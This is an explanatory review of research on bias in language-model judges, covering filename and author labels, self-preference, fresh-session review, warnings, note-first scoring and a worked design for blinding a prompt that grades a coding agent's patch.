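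A filename alone can change the score a current model gives a text. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon scored the writing in four human-written texts from 0 to 10. Each judge scored each text 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document.md" and "Document_from_Claude.md". The effect was typically only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but average scores for the same text under two filenames could differ by up to 0.85 points.

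An evaluator can't correct for the filename's effect by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effect varies between texts. When the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, Sonnet's score fell by 0.56 points for a book excerpt and rose by 0.75 for an exam answer. In a follow-up with 90 AI-written texts, a constant shift explained only about 18% of the variation that labels caused in Sonnet's scores. Giving every file the same name removes the score differences between labels in either direction.

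Evaluators can also make blinding verifiable. In *SGHA* (2026), which tests methods of finding research problems, five judges scored packets without method labels. The researchers froze all outputs before scoring and used the label key only afterward. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) goes further by locking each score cryptographically on a public ledger before anyone discloses the authors. This shows that the scoring came first, but it doesn't make the judge fairer. In the same study, revealing the authors made almost no difference on factual questions but a significant one on geopolitically sensitive questions, so masking is most useful for sensitive questions.

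### Authors a judge can recognize without a name

Hiding names does much less to reduce self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked eight models' answers to medical questions. All eight favored their own answers when the names were visible, and hiding the names changed this very little. The only statistically significant difference was for Claude Opus, whose bias was smaller when the names were visible.

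Popov's follow-up supports the same conclusion. Under a neutral filename, Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher than its general strictness and the texts' general quality predicted. Sol scored its own family's texts 0.34 points higher than predicted, and Sonnet scored its own family's 0.28 points lower. Naming the judge's own family in the filename, instead of a rival, raised Argon's scores by only 0.16 points and each of the others' by 0.02.

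Rewording an answer can hide some of the style that identifies its author. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, studied five judges choosing between two answers about a long text, in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judges recognize it less often and choose the correct answer more often. The same changes had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, so a loss of quality doesn't explain the result.

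Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Self-recognition and self-preference rose. With no difference in style, the judges apparently took the answer they agreed with to be their own. Rewording can't remove that cue without changing the answer. Some of this "self-preference" may also be ordinary error, because a judge that has misread the text will choose its own wrong answer even if it can't identify the author.

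Recognizable work doesn't always lead to bias. Chae and colleagues found no significant self-preference among judges of story elements chosen from a fixed list, although a simple classifier could identify which model made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

These studies didn't test the more obvious rewrite of replacing a self-description such as "I have fully fixed the bug" with "the agent changed two files". The closest evidence is Advani's test of agent runs, in which deleting the last message slightly helped four judges and slightly hurt a fifth.

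### Context that a judge needs

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse judges perform when useful context is hidden from them. Four judges estimated whether 517 programs from an AI-assisted contest would pass. Adding logs of the participant's work with AI raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.70 for Claude and from 0.75 to 0.82 for the OpenAI judge, with no clear change for the other two. The logs stopped where the submitted code first appeared, so they couldn't have contained its result, but they may have included earlier failures.

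The problem statement mattered more. Judges given the full statement and the logs had AUROCs 0.13 to 0.30 higher than under an earlier version of the prompt, which gave only an identifier for each problem. A blinded prompt should therefore keep everything that defines the task, even if it identifies the contest or the customer.

Hiding only part of another judge's opinion can also backfire. In *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a "strict" and a "lenient" judge graded the same text, exchanged scores and reasons, and revised their grades over four rounds. The table shows the typical error against human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged over six fairly small judge models.

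| Procedure | Korean essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Two neutral judges, scores and reasons shared | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores and reasons shared | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Strict and lenient judges, only reasons shared | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Masking the numbers increased the error, but the judges still read each other's arguments, so their opinions weren't independent. The instruction to be strict caused most of the damage by lowering the scores. The experiment is a reason to avoid this kind of partial masking, but the result for one judge alone supports collecting each opinion separately.

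### Starting a new conversation

In Khullar and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was better at telling its own working patches from its failing ones when it rated them in a new conversation.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit for catching planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, documents and presentation scripts, and Song put five errors into each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. F1 combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found.

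| What the reviewer saw | Reported problems that were real | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Whole conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the old conversation, but not clearly better than a single review there. Song originally reported an advantage over the single review too, but later excluded a run whose records couldn't be verified, and the remaining difference could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Repeating the review doesn't seem to help either. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes another test in which a second round of review raised false positives by 62%.

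The two results are compatible because Khullar and colleagues found a strong bias only when a model judged work it had really written, and Song's reviewer had not made the planted errors. The extra session also takes little compute, since Song estimates that it requires reading about 5,000 tokens, while a production conversation often exceeds 50,000. The evaluator needs to copy any requirements the user stated in the old conversation into the new one.

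### Telling the judge to ignore the cue

A warning is useful when the evaluator can't remove a cue. Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to grade by the rubric alone and ignore earlier scores, attempt numbers and notes about revisions. In a separate test, they told it to analyze each criterion step by step before scoring. They first tried each set of instructions on one summary, with 100 calls without the note and 400 with it.

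| Instructions | Score without the note | Score with the note | Change | Tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 515 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 606 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | 546 |

With the warning, the note still lowered the summary's score by about as much as before. The warning raised the average score with the note from 3.82 to 4.04, just above the pass mark, but it raised the score without the note by slightly more. Step-by-step analysis raised only the score without the note. A test of a remedy therefore has to apply it both with and without the cue, because the scores with the cue alone can wrongly suggest that it worked.

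The warning worked better on the compliance messages. The table separates the 219 messages the earlier classifier labeled correctly from the 222 it mislabeled. In both groups, the label shown to GPT-4.1 was always wrong.

| Instructions | Correctly labeled group, GPT-4.1 right: no label shown | Wrong label shown | Mislabeled group, GPT-4.1 right: no label shown | Wrong label shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
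| Standard | 76.3% | 68.5% | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 29.7% | 22.5% |

In the first group, the warning reduced the loss from 7.8 points to zero, with an interval from a 5.0-point loss to a 4.6-point gain. In the second group, the wrong label still prevented some corrections. With step-by-step analysis, GPT-4.1 fixed more of the classifier's mistakes but got more of the other messages wrong.

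The results probably differ partly because a label recommends a particular answer, which a judge can decline to follow. On the summary, the warning stopped GPT-4.1 from following the number, but the note itself still lowered the grade. The scales also differ, in that a slight bias shows up in a decimal score, whereas a category changes only if the bias is strong enough to change the judge's choice.

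The summary result may also apply only to that summary. Its confidence intervals are narrow, at about ±0.03 points for the standard instructions, but they measure only how much GPT-4.1's scores vary when it grades the same text again. The same 1,500 calls could have covered 50 summaries, with five calls per summary for each set of instructions with the note and five without, and would have shown much more about whether warnings help with summaries in general.

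Warnings can also make a judge too suspicious, as the false alarms in Shah and colleagues' test of warnings about records suggest.

### Writing notes before a verdict

Tapwal tested whether judges change their explanations to fit a label. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared 1,000 pairs of summaries. In the main tests, both summaries in a pair came from the same language model, but labels attributed one to a language model and the other to older software. Tapwal also removed the labels, swapped them, replaced them with meaningless badges, and showed swapped labels before correcting them.

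"Proof-Before-Preference" is Tapwal's proposed remedy:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting a passage to support each note. It gives no verdict.
2. The notes become final, and the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5 using only the notes.
3. The scores determine the ranking, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

The table shows how Gemma-2-9B judged the 1,000 pairs. "A" is the summary labeled as the language model's work.

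| Procedure | No labels: A, tie, B | With labels: A, tie, B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 540, 0, 460 | 1,000, 0, 0 |
| Verdict guided by the four criteria | 97, 840, 63 | 680, 215, 105 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 34, 937, 29 | 39, 925, 36 |

Criteria alone did little to reduce the label's effect, but the full procedure almost eliminated it and made verdicts more stable. When Tapwal corrected swapped labels, judges that gave direct verdicts changed them 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% under Proof-Before-Preference. The procedure also reduced the effect of padding a summary or making it sound more confident, which deleting metadata can't do.

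However, the pairs were nearly equal in quality. Two people who checked 100 of them called 94 and 92 of them ties, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have done very well. The experiment doesn't show whether the procedure can still find the better summary when there is one. Tapwal gives no confidence intervals. Chance can't explain a difference as large as Gemma's, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between models. Tapwal also didn't measure the cost.

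The results for swapped labels are hard to interpret. The main text reports that judges giving direct verdicts hardly moved toward the side the false labels favored, but the appendix describes strong movement toward it.

The evidence about explanations is also weaker than the evidence about verdicts. In cases where the verdict stayed the same, Tapwal found distances of 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, between explanations with and without labels. By the stated formula, anything above 0.5 means the two texts point in opposite directions, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same verdict. About 43% of Mistral's explanations matched the label in their wording, the highest share of any judge, but we can't tell whether that is high without the same figure for unlabeled explanations.

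Scoring separate criteria may help in other formats too. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that false author labels moved votes for the best text by up to 50 percentage points and ratings of specific qualities by up to 12. But a tiny change in a judge's assessment can flip a vote between two similar texts, so these figures don't prove that the criteria made judges less biased.

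### Combining verdicts from different frames

Asking a question in both positive and negated form can reveal doubtful verdicts. Suppose a judge answers "Was this response harmful?" and "Did this response avoid harm?" for 100 responses. It passes 80 under both questions and fails 9 under both. It contradicts itself on the other 11, answering "no" to both questions for 8 and "yes" to both for 3. The pass rate is 88% with the first question and 83% with the second. Their average, 85.5%, counts each contradiction as half a pass. A more careful evaluator would send the 11 contradictory cases to a person.

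Hwang and colleagues measured how often judges contradict themselves between two wordings, but they didn't test whether combining the answers makes the results more accurate. Combining answers can't fix a mistake that the judge makes under both wordings.

*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested a related method on models that answer questions. In four calls, the model answers, restates the question in the opposite framing, writes a guideline for treating both versions consistently, and revises its answer. On questions about social stereotypes, this reduced the average gap between positive and negative framings by 92%. However, the correct answer in that test was always "unknown", so a method that only made models more cautious would also have closed the gap. A judge that became more cautious might stop giving verdicts.

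Averaging several judges' scores removes only the biases that differ between them. On Popov's human-written texts, filenames crediting an AI changed Sol's scores by −0.09 points, Sonnet's by +0.12 and Argon's by −0.20, for an average of about −0.06. On the AI-written texts, all three judges scored files with an AI's name 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than files with a person's name, so averaging would leave a penalty of 0.12 points.

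A panel of judges can also perform worse than its best member. When Amin and colleagues combined their four judges, the panel's AUROC was about 0.07 higher than the average judge's but lower than the strongest judge's.

### Recording a score before showing the context

*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* and *SGHA* use part of the forensic method of sequential unmasking, since both record scores before anyone reveals who or what produced the work. But neither tests whether a judge that sees the context afterward gives a more accurate final score. Proof-Before-Preference doesn't test this either, because the judge can see the labels while writing its notes.

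Language models have one advantage over human examiners, who can't forget a judgment they have written down. An evaluator can save a model's first score, then start a new conversation that includes the work and the extra context but not that score, so the first score can't anchor the second.

### Blinding one grading prompt

Suppose a coding agent has revised a program that handles dates, and a judge must grade the new patch. The table shows what to do with each field that the pipeline would normally put in the prompt.

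| Field | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | "Make the export handle leap years" | Keep, and add requirements from the original conversation |
| Rubric | Correctness from 0 to 5, with each score defined | Keep |
| Patch | The changed code and the code around it | Keep |
| Code comments | "Reviewed and correct" | Keep explanations, delete praise |
| Test results | "41 of 42 tests passed" | Keep, but copy them from the test program and not from the agent |
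| Filename | "fix_from_claude_v3" | Replace with "submission" |
| Author | The agent's name | Hide |
| Review history | "Attempt 3, prior score 2.5" | Hide |
| Consequence | "Low scores lead to retraining" | Hide |
| Agent's summary | "The bug is fully fixed" | Show after the first score |
| Earlier reviewer's comment | "Treats 2100 as a leap year" | Show after the first score, without the reviewer's grade |
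| Security scan | "No problems found" | Show after the first score, and state what the scanner can miss |

The reviewer's comment is worth showing because the judge can check it against the code. The old score of 2.5 gives the judge nothing to check and may refer to an earlier draft. If the score applies to the current patch, the pipeline can combine it with the judge's score afterward.

In the first call, the judge sees only the fields marked "keep" and the neutral filename. It writes notes that quote the relevant lines, then gives a score. The pipeline stores the score and applies the pass mark itself. A second call, in a new conversation, adds the three fields marked "show after the first score". If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the pass mark, a person looks at the patch.

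Before using the new prompt, the developer can change the hidden fields at random and confirm that the text of the first call stays identical. This check requires no model calls and catches leaks such as an author's name in a file header.

The developer then runs a paired test on old patches whose quality is known, grading each with the old prompt and with the new first call. The test should run in the real pipeline, because the way the judge receives the text can change the bias. In a small check by Popov on one text, a filename crediting Claude raised Sonnet's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the name and text were in the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file.

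The results might look like this:

| Patches | Passed, old prompt | Passed, new prompt | Changed from pass to fail | Changed from fail to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 faulty | 45 | 27 | 24 | 6 |
| 150 working | 138 | 135 | 7 | 4 |

The false pass rate falls from 30% to 18%. If the new prompt made no difference, the 30 changed verdicts on faulty patches should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would then happen only about once in 700 tests. The 7-to-4 split on working patches could easily be chance. If many more working patches had failed, the developer would need to restore the hidden fields one at a time to find which one the judge needed.

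The second call needs the same test. If its scores don't separate working patches from faulty ones better than the first call's do, the developer can drop both the second call and the extra context.
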